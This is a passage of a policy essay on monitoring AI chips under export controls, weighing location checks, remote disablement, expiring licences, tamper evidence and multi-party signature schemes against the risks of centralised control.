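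Remote disablement is closer to Clipper because an outsider holds a secret that can be used against the device's user. That secret lets the outsider shut the machine down rather than read what is on it, and its theft could do more harm. Stolen Clipper keys would have exposed conversations, whereas a stolen disablement key could halt data centres in many countries on the same day. The comparison with Clipper therefore understates the danger that Reber describes.

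With offline licensing, an attacker could disable chips without stealing the key, by keeping the issuer out of action until existing licences expired. Most owners could withstand a month's disruption if licences lasted a year and had staggered renewal dates, but not if they lasted an hour. Shorter licences therefore make every chip more dependent on the issuer's security.

Nvidia's customers already depend on the company keeping its firmware signing key secret. An H100 runs only firmware with a valid signature, so a thief with the key could in principle write firmware that spied on users or stopped their chips. A mandate for remote disablement would add a second secret of this kind, which a government might hold, but a mandate for pings would not.

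### What a ping adds to a chip

Supporters of location checks reply that the sensitive parts are already in the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would use the attestation keys in today's advanced AI chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes Nvidia's version as an optional software update. The update relies on the GPU's confidential-computing features, which use a trusted execution environment to protect customers' data. The Center warned that the mechanism would need extra components and electricity and would slow chips down. That might be true of new security hardware, but signing an occasional random number takes very little computing power.

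The main addition would be a program on the server that passes challenges to the chip and returns its signed replies. Like any new code, it could have bugs, and an attacker might use one to get into the server. Designers can limit the damage by giving the program few permissions. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) describes Nvidia's service as read-only, meaning that it collects readings from GPUs and does not change how they run. Nvidia has also published the code of the program that customers install, so outsiders can check it for flaws and for functions that shouldn't be there.

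However, the same hardware may be too weak to stop a dishonest owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips such as the H100 appear to have protection against firmware rollback, in which an owner reinstalls an old version with known security flaws, but concludes that this protection is probably inadequate and that new chips could be needed. Regulators therefore have to choose between software on existing chips, which adds little danger for honest users but is easier for smugglers to defeat, and stronger hardware, which would be harder to cheat but where any mistake could last as long as the chip.

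The June amendment favours software, since it doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes or kill switches. This greatly weakens the single-point-of-failure objection, at least for the first rule.

### Data centres with no internet connection

The trade associations also pointed out that the bill assumed every data centre had a reliable connection. Many are "air-gapped", with no link to outside networks, and others connect only from time to time. Operators of military and other sensitive sites choose isolation because remote hackers can't reach a machine without a connection. A rule that forced such a site to go online to answer pings would make the site less secure, however well written the ping software was.

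The US House of Representatives' draft substitute, whose file name is dated 15 July, offered on-site audits as an alternative six days before the associations sent their letter. An isolated site would still depend on the Commerce Department to make audits available.

Audits bring security risks because the operator has to admit inspectors and perhaps let them connect equipment to an isolated network. The operator could reduce the risk from outside equipment by using its own computer. An inspector would choose a random number, the computer would pass it to a chip, and the inspector would take away only the chip's signed reply. The computer couldn't forge the signature, and the operator could keep the computer afterwards. The inspector would have to confirm that the site really was isolated, since a hidden link could carry the number to a chip somewhere else.

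### Nvidia's distinction between software and hardware

Some advocates of kill switches point to the remote-wipe feature on smartphones, which lets an owner erase a lost phone. Nvidia rejects the comparison, arguing that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. Nvidia's own monitoring product was also optional and user-controlled at first, when the company introduced it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service".

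That changed with the November 2026 rule for overseas neoclouds. Nvidia now describes the product as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg saw the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

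Making a program compulsory puts it on more machines, which makes any bug more valuable to an attacker, even though the mandate adds no bugs itself. It also prevents owners from removing the program when someone finds a bug, whereas a customer who had opted in could uninstall it immediately. A well-designed mandate would let owners switch off a faulty check at once and rely on audits until a repair was ready. The June amendment goes part of the way, because any duty to report a failed check would have to allow reasonable time for repairs.

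Nvidia's warning about hardware is more convincing, because a company can often fix software within days but may be unable to fix a fault in the silicon at all. Software can still be dangerous if it has the wrong powers. If a program enforced expiring licences, an outsider could stop the chip by withholding a licence, even if the program was open to inspection and easy to patch, and the buyer had agreed to it in a contract.

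For security, it matters more whether the mechanism can control the chip or only report on it. If owners can inspect updates before installing them, Nvidia's compulsory software and a compulsory ping can only report, so neither is a kill switch. Reber's statement is therefore a good argument against remote disablement but a much weaker one against location checks, which Nvidia itself was requiring by November 2026.

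### How well chips keep their secrets

Pings work only if the chip keeps its key secret, which recent research gives reason to doubt. Ansari's April 2026 review describes a long series of weaknesses in Intel's earlier trusted execution environments. It also notes that protected hardware can leak information through side channels, and that designers of these systems generally don't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Some of the cryptography is fixed in the hardware, so if a method becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip.

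GPUs have the same limitation. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, say that Nvidia's confidential-computing system does not resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, citing an Nvidia white paper from August 2025. They conclude that such an attacker might be able to extract a chip's key with specialised laboratory equipment. A decoy holding the key could then answer pings in the chip's place.

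Extracting a key this way would deceive the verifier, but it wouldn't harm other owners, because each chip has a different key. Location checks could still indirectly harm cloud customers, who rely on the same hardware to keep their data from the data centre's operator. If the checks made stolen keys useful to smugglers, more people would have a reason to develop ways of stealing them, and a dishonest operator could use those methods against its customers.

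The threat to the location system depends on what it costs to extract each chip's key. If a chip costs $30,000, as assumed earlier, a laboratory that charged $3,000 to extract its key would raise a smuggler's costs by 10%, an increase many buyers in China might gladly pay. A charge of $30,000 would double those costs. A software flaw is more worrying because a smuggler who found one could use it on thousands of chips for almost nothing.

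### Recognising a chip by its physical differences

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy out of its memory. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. This order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A random number called a seed sets the delays in the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip.

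The manufacturer would run the program with many seeds before selling the chip and store the resulting fingerprints. To check the chip later, a server would send it one of those seeds, compare the new fingerprint with the stored one and time the reply. The server would never use the same seed twice, because the owner could have saved the earlier fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, running the program ten times on each GPU for each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as references and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. From a single test run, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they were right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. At the bottom of that range, a verifier would still have 15,000 failures for every million chips checked. Identification would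 also become harder with more chips to tell apart, and the experiment did not establish that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run of the fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds, but a location check depends on differences of a few thousandths of a second. An owner who made the program run just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. That is more than the 26-millisecond round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen, so the owner could move the chip between them and still reply on time. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster execution could hide a move, and that an owner might learn to simulate the chip. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret until a check.

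Registering chips would also take time. If each seed needs eight reference runs, monthly checks for five years would use 60 seeds and occupy the chip for about 23 minutes before sale. Daily checks over the same period would raise that registration time to nearly 12 hours. Chips that smugglers already hold would be hard to register, since the verifier needs trustworthy fingerprints from the start.

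### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

No current method can guarantee that a determined owner will never break a chip's protections. Ansari argues that hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs more than complying. This argument depends on who would attack the hardware. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties will mostly attack software, and signed firmware and similar protections can in principle stop them. Well-funded criminal groups could physically attack only selected chips. A state with specialised laboratories could probably break any individual chip, but it would struggle to break thousands, and inspectors might find the damage.

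Ansari takes this idea of tamper evidence from nuclear inspections. An inspector's seal on a container of nuclear material is easy to cut but hard to replace without leaving a trace. Inspectors could similarly check a sample of chips for signs of tampering. If a government had tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that had been altered. If the examination destroyed the chips, the sample would cost $9 million at $30,000 each. If inspectors could recognise only half of the altered chips, they would need to examine about 600 to have the same chance of detecting one.

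A smuggler with an extracted key faces a similar risk. The decoy may answer every ping correctly, but an inspector who opens the server will not find the right chip. The verifier can then stop sales to that buyer and investigate its other orders. Tamper evidence suits location checks well if inspectors can make surprise visits and the government acts on what they find. It would not help against a backdoor that a state had inserted during design or manufacture. Ansari considers such a backdoor a more serious threat because every chip in a production run would carry it.

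Detecting tampering after the fact is much less useful for remote disablement than for location checks. A regulator that discovers a faked location a month late can still punish the buyer, but a hospital gains little from learning a month later who switched off its servers. A system that can disable chips therefore has to keep intruders out.

Some designs have the chip respond to tampering by itself. Ansari describes a version of FlexHEG that would erase its secrets if it detected an intrusion and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. This would make keys harder to steal, but a faulty sensor could destroy an honest owner's chip, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the sensor could disable the chip deliberately. A seal that only records the intrusion avoids both dangers, but someone must inspect it in person.

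## Who could misuse central control of chips

The centralisation objection is that the officials and companies running a monitoring system could misuse it against chip owners, even if good security keeps intruders out. Sastry and colleagues, who see promise in regulating AI through compute, observed in 2024 that control over computation was fairly widely distributed, even though a few firms dominated chip production. They warned that more central authority over large concentrations of compute would carry serious risks, because concentrated power has historically led to suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and bad economic decisions.

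### Governments and their opponents

A government could misuse a monitoring system even without a kill switch. Suppose it wants to punish a cloud company that hosts an opposition party's services. Officials could use a register of chips and their users to see how many imported chips the company depends on and where they are. They could then open an investigation or delay the company's next export licence.

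False alarms would give officials many pretexts for selective enforcement. In the earlier example of a million monitored chips, about 10,000 fail the check each month for innocent reasons. Officials with too few staff to follow up every failure could investigate companies they disfavour and ignore their friends' failures. Each investigation would start from a real missed reply, so the targeted company could prove bias only by finding out how officials had treated other companies whose chips failed.

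The target could also be an ally. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues from a European standpoint that American tracking mechanisms would turn kill switches from "exaggerated internet rumors" into a real threat. Kellerman overstates what tracking alone would do, since a location check can't stop a chip. But Europeans have recently seen an American company disconnect someone whom the US government had sanctioned.

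### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity, issued arrest warrants in 2024 for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 by sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that American companies could no longer give a sanctioned person financial, material or technological services, and that offenders risked up to 20 years in prison. Khan lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

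Accounts conflict over who cut Khan off. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had blocked the account because of the sanctions. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports the reply of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the company had never stopped serving the court. Microsoft's Danish office also denied stopping service, but its statement referred to the process that led to the "sanctioned official" being disconnected. Both can be true, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his. In February 2026 a Microsoft director, Hugh Milward, told a British parliamentary committee that the court itself had decided to turn off the account. Microsoft later asked the committee to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Who made the decision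 remains unclear, but Microsoft's own statement leaves little doubt that the sanctions led to it.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave those companies six months to end their business with it. The immediate effect was milder because the Treasury issued four licences the same day (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). One exempted information technology services. Another allowed, for 180 days, the activities needed to keep the court running, which the State Department said would give member countries time to make progress on US complaints.

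That 180-day licence resembles an expiring chip licence. The court can keep operating until early April 2027, and the US government can make renewal depend on what other governments do before then. An issuer of chip licences could apply the same pressure without sending a stop command.

Europe has used this power too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, complaining that it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored the services within days, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The legal-affairs site Lawfare points out that orders to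 suspend core digital services are rare and have always been narrow.

However, companies may go further than the orders require. JusticeInfo describes how vague terms such as "material support" encourage companies to cancel contracts that the sanctions may still allow. Leaving a provider is also slow. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, an open-source alternative from a German public company, but it kept using other Microsoft products.

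### What a mandate adds to existing powers

Neither case involved AI chips, but a government could cut off rented chips in the same way, by ordering the cloud provider to close the customer's account. Customers that own their chips are better protected, because chips in their own building would keep running even if sanctions stopped Nvidia from supplying repairs and updates. The table shows what monitoring or remote disablement would add to the powers governments and companies already have.

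| Existing power | Its main limit | What monitoring would add | What remote disablement would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an export licence | Does not reach chips already delivered | A record of who has those chips | A way to stop them |
| Sanctioning a customer | Works through companies that obey the order | Evidence of front companies and hidden stocks | A way to act without the customer's suppliers |
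| Closing a cloud account | Affects only rented chips | Reports that could trigger a closure | A way to reach chips the customer owns |
| Withholding or changing firmware | Owners can often keep using the old version | A legal duty to run a particular program | A stop command that the chip must obey |

Remote disablement would also be easier to use than any existing power. A sanctions order has to be carried out by a company, which may delay, ask for an exemption or negotiate, as Microsoft did with the European Union over Nayara. If officials could send the stop command themselves, nobody outside the government would have a chance to object before the chips stopped.

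### Chip makers and cloud providers

Companies could misuse the same tools against their customers. Sastry and colleagues mention that chip makers could use remote enforcement to automatically punish breaches of their terms of service. A manufacturer might, for example, slow the chips of a customer that had resold some of them without permission. Today the manufacturer would have to sue or refuse the next order, but a law requiring an enforcement feature on every exported chip would give it a quicker remedy.

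Cloud providers are in a similar position. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says three companies control two-thirds of AI compute. Wheeler (2026) says they protect their lead through preferential access, bundled services, long contracts and opaque prices. Some large providers also develop AI models and so compete with their customers. A provider that had to ask about planned training runs could learn when a rival was about to start one. It can already infer much of this from billing records, but a legal duty to ask would make it harder for the customer to refuse to answer.

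A mandate could also limit what providers do with their power. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to decide who may use large amounts of compute, because providers profit from approving too many customers. This deals with lax enforcement, but a provider that wants to hold back a rival could use an identity check as an excuse to turn it away. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues for nondiscriminatory access to essential inputs such as compute. A duty to serve every lawful customer on the same terms would at least force a provider to justify a refusal.

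The Chip Security Act could give American cloud firms a competitive advantage, since they could often comply with a formal statement while foreign firms faced audits or pings. The Commerce Department would have to ensure that this difference reflected the risk of smuggling and did not simply favour American providers.

### Large developers and open-source work

Sastry and colleagues also warn that corporations may try to use the state's power for their own ends. One way is to support rules whose fixed costs hurt smaller rivals. If complying with a reporting rule costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 2% of a $100 million training budget but 40% of a $5 million one.

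A threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations avoids most of this problem, because it spares universities and start-ups. The Chip Security Act has no such threshold for developers, but it exempts chips that stay in the United States, so it would barely affect American academics. A Malaysian university that imported one server could face the same checks as a large cloud company, unless the Commerce Department used its power to set lighter requirements.

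Open-source developers also worry that they could be denied compute. Many publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and then can't withdraw the model or monitor its use. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which cloud providers would grant large amounts of compute only to developers that met safety conditions. If those conditions included control over the model after release, no developer of open-weight models could meet them. Ramzanali told a US Senate committee in July 2026 (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*) that the government should require testing before release, with safeguards suited to open and closed models, but that no testing requirement should lead to a ban on open weights.

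Libertarians go further and regard the need for permission itself as the harm. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer for the view that digital technology has done so much for economic growth largely because most computing is "permissionless". If people have to ask first, a regulator may reject an idea whose value nobody can yet prove, and companies have reason not to criticise a regulator they depend on. Tech Policy Press' *Zuckerberg's AI manifesto lost it at compute* cites an earlier version of this thinking from Ithiel de Sola Pool, who argued in 1984 that electronic publishing could bring new freedom through "distributed intelligence" if governments did not centralise control.

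The same commentary is sceptical of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who praises decentralised open-weight models. It considers binding, transparent regulation a more effective check. Open weights spread power over models, but users still need chips to run them. If three companies own most of those chips, users can download a model freely but still need a large provider's permission to use it at scale.

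The theory of regulatory capture does not explain the politics of the Chip Security Act well. Nvidia dominates the market and could absorb the cost of tracking more easily than a small competitor, yet it has publicly opposed mandatory tracking. The firms that sell location technology, which are small, supported the bill. Industry influence is easier to see in the changes that made the bill more flexible, although flexibility also helps small firms.

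### From smuggling to other purposes

A location check would give officials good reason to ask for more information. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell the difference, officials would need the user's name and perhaps details of the workload. If they found violations they could not stop, they might ask for a way to disable the chip. Each step would be easier than the last because the chips would already be sending data to someone.

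The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks it "very possible" that US policymakers would eventually require kill switches, and cites RAND's January 2024 proposal for offline licensing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also describes the draft as a prohibition, but its kill-switch clause does not amount to a ban.

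The bill's history gives some support to both sides. Its sponsors dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, so the powers over chips themselves have shrunk. But the December defence package would add licensing for remote access, according to McGuire. That would extend control from chips to their users, though through a separate provision that Congress can debate and reject. Critics have more reason to fear that an official will expand control by reading an existing clause broadly, such as the one on "any other method" against unauthorised use.

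A rule can also reach more people without any change of purpose. The October 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data, because much smaller models of this kind might help someone design a weapon. Better algorithms would push other thresholds down too. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²³ after ten years, and training would cost about $100,000 instead of $100 million, even if chips became no cheaper. A regulator tracking that capability would have to monitor university laboratories and small companies, although one that cared only about the most powerful models could keep the threshold where it was or raise it.

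Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year and setting limits, preferably in statute, on what information regulators can demand and from whom. Annual reviews alone would be weak protection, because a review can lower a threshold as easily as raise it. Statutory limits are stronger because officials can't remove them on their own.

### Mueller's objection to governing AI through compute

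Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that the whole project requires far more control than its supporters admit. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that AI is a collection of uses for a "digital ecosystem" of computing devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate technology. Mueller traces every problem now blamed on AI back to earlier stages in the development of computing and the internet.

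In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller compares five proposals for governing AI with the four parts of the computing ecosystem (chips, networks, software and data) and concludes that governing AI means "total control of distributed computing". If Mueller is right, developers will keep finding ways round the rules of a regulator that controls only one part. A developer that can't buy restricted chips can rent them over a network. If the regulator restricts renting, the developer can write software that gets more out of ordinary chips, or download a model that someone else has trained. To close these gaps, the regulator has to control networks, software and data as well.

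Mueller expects controls this broad to damage free expression, competition and people's ability to explore new uses of computing. No state has authority over the whole ecosystem, so the proposals tend either to be unworkable or to need "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on their supporters. Mueller would instead regulate particular applications. For example, a health regulator could set rules for AI that reads medical scans without knowing where anyone's chips are.

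This is a serious objection to any plan to stop everyone in the world from building a dangerous AI system, but it is weaker against the Chip Security Act, which has a narrower aim. Commerce could catch more smugglers by tracking some data-centre chips, even if it had no control over software or data. Even partial success would help, because each chip smugglers failed to deliver would leave their customers with less compute.

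The two positions are closer on what happens if the narrow approach stops working. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that developers might one day train powerful models by linking many gaming GPUs, which would make industrial and consumer chips harder to distinguish. They say governments might then have to rely more on tools other than compute. Mueller's reasoning suggests that governments would instead extend their controls to consumer chips. Nobody can know in advance which will happen, but a law that named the covered chips and required a new vote to add others would make it harder to extend the controls.

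Regulating applications also has a weakness, because the rules take effect only once someone uses a system. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, such as a catastrophe or a threat to national security. In *The Myth of AGI*, however, Mueller finds three connected fallacies in predictions of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks). How much central control of compute readers will accept probably depends on how plausible they think a catastrophe is.

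### Countries with few chips or none

Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues use "Compute South" for countries whose cloud chips suit running AI models better than training them, and "Compute Desert" for countries with no public cloud AI chips. Governments in both groups would have little influence over a monitoring system designed in Washington. The affected countries had no vote when the Biden administration capped exports of AI compute to most of the world in January 2025, or when the Trump administration later rescinded the caps.

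Under a mandate, a country in the Compute South that wanted more chips would have to accept checks whose results went to a foreign government. A country in the Compute Desert would have nothing to monitor, but its companies and hospitals would depend entirely on foreign cloud providers, which could cut them off as Microsoft cut off Nayara. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations that control compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. If so, these countries would have little say over which languages and diseases AI developers worked on.

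The inequality would exist without a mandate, and monitoring could even reduce it if honest buyers received larger shipments in return, though the June amendment doesn't promise them any. Publicly owned compute would help more directly. The European Union's AI Factories offer European users time on supercomputers that member states have pooled, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a cloud provider's monitoring tools could support a shared system like this as well as export controls. Poorer countries would need someone else to pay for the machines.

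### The dangers of unmonitored compute

Unmonitored compute could also concentrate power. A company or state might quietly gather enough chips to build an AI system that gave it a decisive military or economic advantage, and everyone else might find out too late to respond. A critic who worries only about governments would overlook the extensive control that private firms already have. *Digital disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, argues that leading AI firms have "infrastructural power" outside state control, because a handful of them dominate the chips, compute and models that others rely on.

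Regulators would struggle to detect such a project. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures supplied by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed every relevant training run. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but they can't show whether it is training a model that would worry neighbouring countries.

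This is a good reason to want more information about large AI projects. It is a much weaker reason for remote disablement, because whoever controlled it could stop rivals' projects and continue their own. Monitoring would also increase one government's advantage if that government could see everyone else's chips while keeping its own hidden.

The Chip Security Act has this flaw because it would give Washington more information about chips abroad but none about secret projects in the United States, where many of the most powerful models come from. A law meant to prevent a hidden concentration of power would have to cover domestic data centres, including the government's own, and let someone outside the government see the results. A further step would be to share the power to approve training runs. Sastry and colleagues think this would make it harder for anyone to act alone, but that each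 party with a veto could block everyone else.

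## Dividing control among several parties

Designers of a monitoring system can limit the power of the people who run it by leaving out the capabilities most open to abuse, such as remote disablement, and by requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses the rest. Leaving a capability out is more reliable, because nobody can then seize control of it.

### Starting with less power

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for governments that regulate AI through compute:

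1. Exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't meant for AI.
2. Use practices and technologies that protect privacy. Ideally the regulator would learn only whether a company had complied.
3. Control compute only to prevent harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
4. Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
5. Limit the regulator's powers and procedures, in statute if possible.

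A regulator gives up little by following the first guardrail. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022. The Chip Security Act largely follows this guardrail by covering data-centre products and exempting ordinary processors.

The Act does less well on the fourth. A review should ask whether a rule has become too loose or too strict, for instance because a controlled chip is now freely available elsewhere. The Act's later assessments mainly ask whether Commerce should add or replace mechanisms, and they stop after a few years. Sastry and colleagues suggest a better model, the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which is legally required to review its controlled list at least every two years.

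The third guardrail applies most directly to kill switches. Sastry and colleagues think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Smuggling rarely meets that test, because a diverted chip adds to a rival's computing power gradually, and officials who detect the diversion can cut off the buyer. The best counterargument is that officials can't recover a chip from Shenzhen. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licensing chips exported to places with a high risk of theft, so that a stolen chip would soon lose most of its value. But every honest buyer there would also depend on whoever issues the licences.

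A system that only verifies claims avoids this dependence. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that verification alone would give governments no new way to restrict anyone, and that owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. The ability to refuse protects owners less if refusing means losing access to new chips, as it does for the overseas cloud firms that must now run Nvidia's tracking software.

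Designers could also restrict chips without giving anyone a switch to control them. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that exchange data at full speed within a fixed group but very slowly with chips outside it. A buyer could run ordinary AI services on one group but couldn't efficiently combine thousands of groups to train a leading model. No official could tighten the limit later to punish a particular owner. But the limit might slow harmless scientific work that needs many connected chips, and nobody has settled how fast connections outside the group should be.

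### Who holds the location records

A location system needs someone to run the landmark servers, someone to know where each chip should be and someone to investigate failures. CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would be checking its own customers if it ran the servers, and putting BIS in charge of them would send every reply to the agency that punishes exporters.

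CSET leaves open who should keep the list of intended locations, and privacy is a reason not to choose BIS. The server operator could see each chip's identity and reply time, the designer could keep the list of owners and addresses, and BIS could receive only the records of chips that fail the check. Officials would then need help from both the operator and the designer to map a company's whole fleet. The operator would still depend on BIS for its certificate, but a fixed term and published reasons for any removal would make the operator harder to pressure.

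The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion. This doesn't guarantee such a separation, because Commerce could keep its own register. According to the legislation-tracking site LegisTrack, the 2025 bill already gave the Secretary that power. The optional reporting duty in the June 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is also broader than the Fund suggests. It could apply to any failed check that a company hadn't resolved in a reasonable time, which is much weaker evidence of diversion.

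The campaigners' case is also in tension with itself. To explain the industry's resistance, they quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If that is right, companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide which failures to report. CSET's independent operator would address this problem better, but it would add another organisation that could leak the data.

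### How several signatures can control one chip

An H100 accepts new firmware if it has a valid signature from Nvidia alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second of three linked papers on FlexHEG, describes a chip that would require several signatures. The chip would store the public keys of, for example, five approved signers. When an update arrived, the chip would calculate the update's hash, check each signature against that hash and count each valid signer once. Engineers call this a *k*-of-*n* scheme, because the chip would install the update only if at least *k* of the *n* keyholders had signed it.

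The number of signatures required could depend on how important the change is. Three might be enough to adjust a threshold within an agreed range, and four to replace the whole firmware. Updates could also change the list of signers. If three signatures were enough for that, three keyholders could remove the other two and share control among themselves, so changes to the list need the strictest rule.

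Sastry and colleagues suggest using shared signatures to approve large training runs. The chips would start work only after every party had signed the request. Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person to open it. The signers would need to know enough about a training run to judge its risk, which might expose trade secrets unless zero-knowledge proofs were used.

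To see how the number of required signatures affects the risk of misuse, suppose that five bodies hold one key each, and that each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the system. There are ten ways to choose three bodies from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Including the chances of four and five, the chance that at least three are compromised is 0.86%.

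Suppose, separately, that each honest body has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request because of caution, politics or a lost key. The table shows both risks.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abuser controls enough keys | Chance that refusals block a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| One body with the only key | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
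| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving five governments a master key each would be four times as dangerous as giving one to a single government, because an abuser would need only one of them. Requiring all five keys almost eliminates abuse but blocks two in five legitimate requests. Requiring any three makes both risks less than a tenth as large as they are with a single keyholder. The right choice depends on whether abuse or a blocked request would do more damage. A command to shut down a country's chips should probably need all five signatures, but an urgent security repair should need fewer.

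### When the same government can pressure several keyholders

The calculation fails if the keyholders aren't independent. Suppose that three of the five are American companies, and that there is a 10% chance that the US government orders all three to sign. That order would produce the three signatures needed, so the chance of abuse under three-of-five is 10% instead of 0.9%, which is no better than with a single keyholder. Even if all five had to sign, the risk would be 0.1%, a hundred times what it would be if all five were independent.

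When the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court, the order applied to American technology companies generally, so the court couldn't have protected itself by dividing its contracts among several of them.

Shared technology can have the same effect. If all five bodies keep their keys in the same model of signing device, and there is a 2% chance that a thief finds a flaw in it, no choice of threshold can bring the risk below 2%. The keyholders therefore need different equipment as well as different governments.

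The drawback of independence is that governments that can't pressure one another are also more likely to disagree. If each of five rivals independently had a 30% chance of refusing a legitimate request, requiring approval from all five would block it 83% of the time, while requiring approval from any three would block it 16% of the time. Allies would approve repairs more reliably, but they might also approve the same abuse.

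### Licences that expire

The owner of a chip controls which messages reach it and can block a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of the FlexHEG papers, therefore calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops unless someone renews its licence, so blocking messages doesn't keep it running.

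This means an abuser can stop a chip by preventing signatures instead of obtaining them. If renewal required all five keyholders, any one of them could stop every chip by doing nothing. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states. This rule would protect owners well, because on the earlier figures the chance that all five would fall under an abuser's control and withhold a licence is 0.001%. But it would enforce export controls badly, because there would be a 41% chance that at least one was willing to license a smuggler.

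*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a central authority would govern the licences and could use renewals as a "pause button" for AI development it considered dangerous. The authority could act faster than a committee of rival states, but anyone who captured it would control every chip in the system.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that manufacturers could deliver in a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chip would need firmware verification to stop the owner from installing software that bypassed licences, and secure memory that survives a loss of power to record which licences had been used. It would also need rollback protection to stop the owner from restoring older firmware without the licence check, and the H100's rollback protection is probably inadequate.

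The chip also has to measure how long its licence has lasted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles. With a counter, an operator could leave chips idle and save up their allowance for a large secret run, so the verifier might also need reports of how much each chip had been used. Each licence could state the oldest firmware version the chip may run, which would force owners to install security updates. A three-month licence would let owners delay an update for up to three months. A shorter licence would speed up updates but make owners depend more closely on the issuer.

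Instead of loading new licences by hand, an isolated data centre could receive them through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. No information could then leave the data centre through that link.

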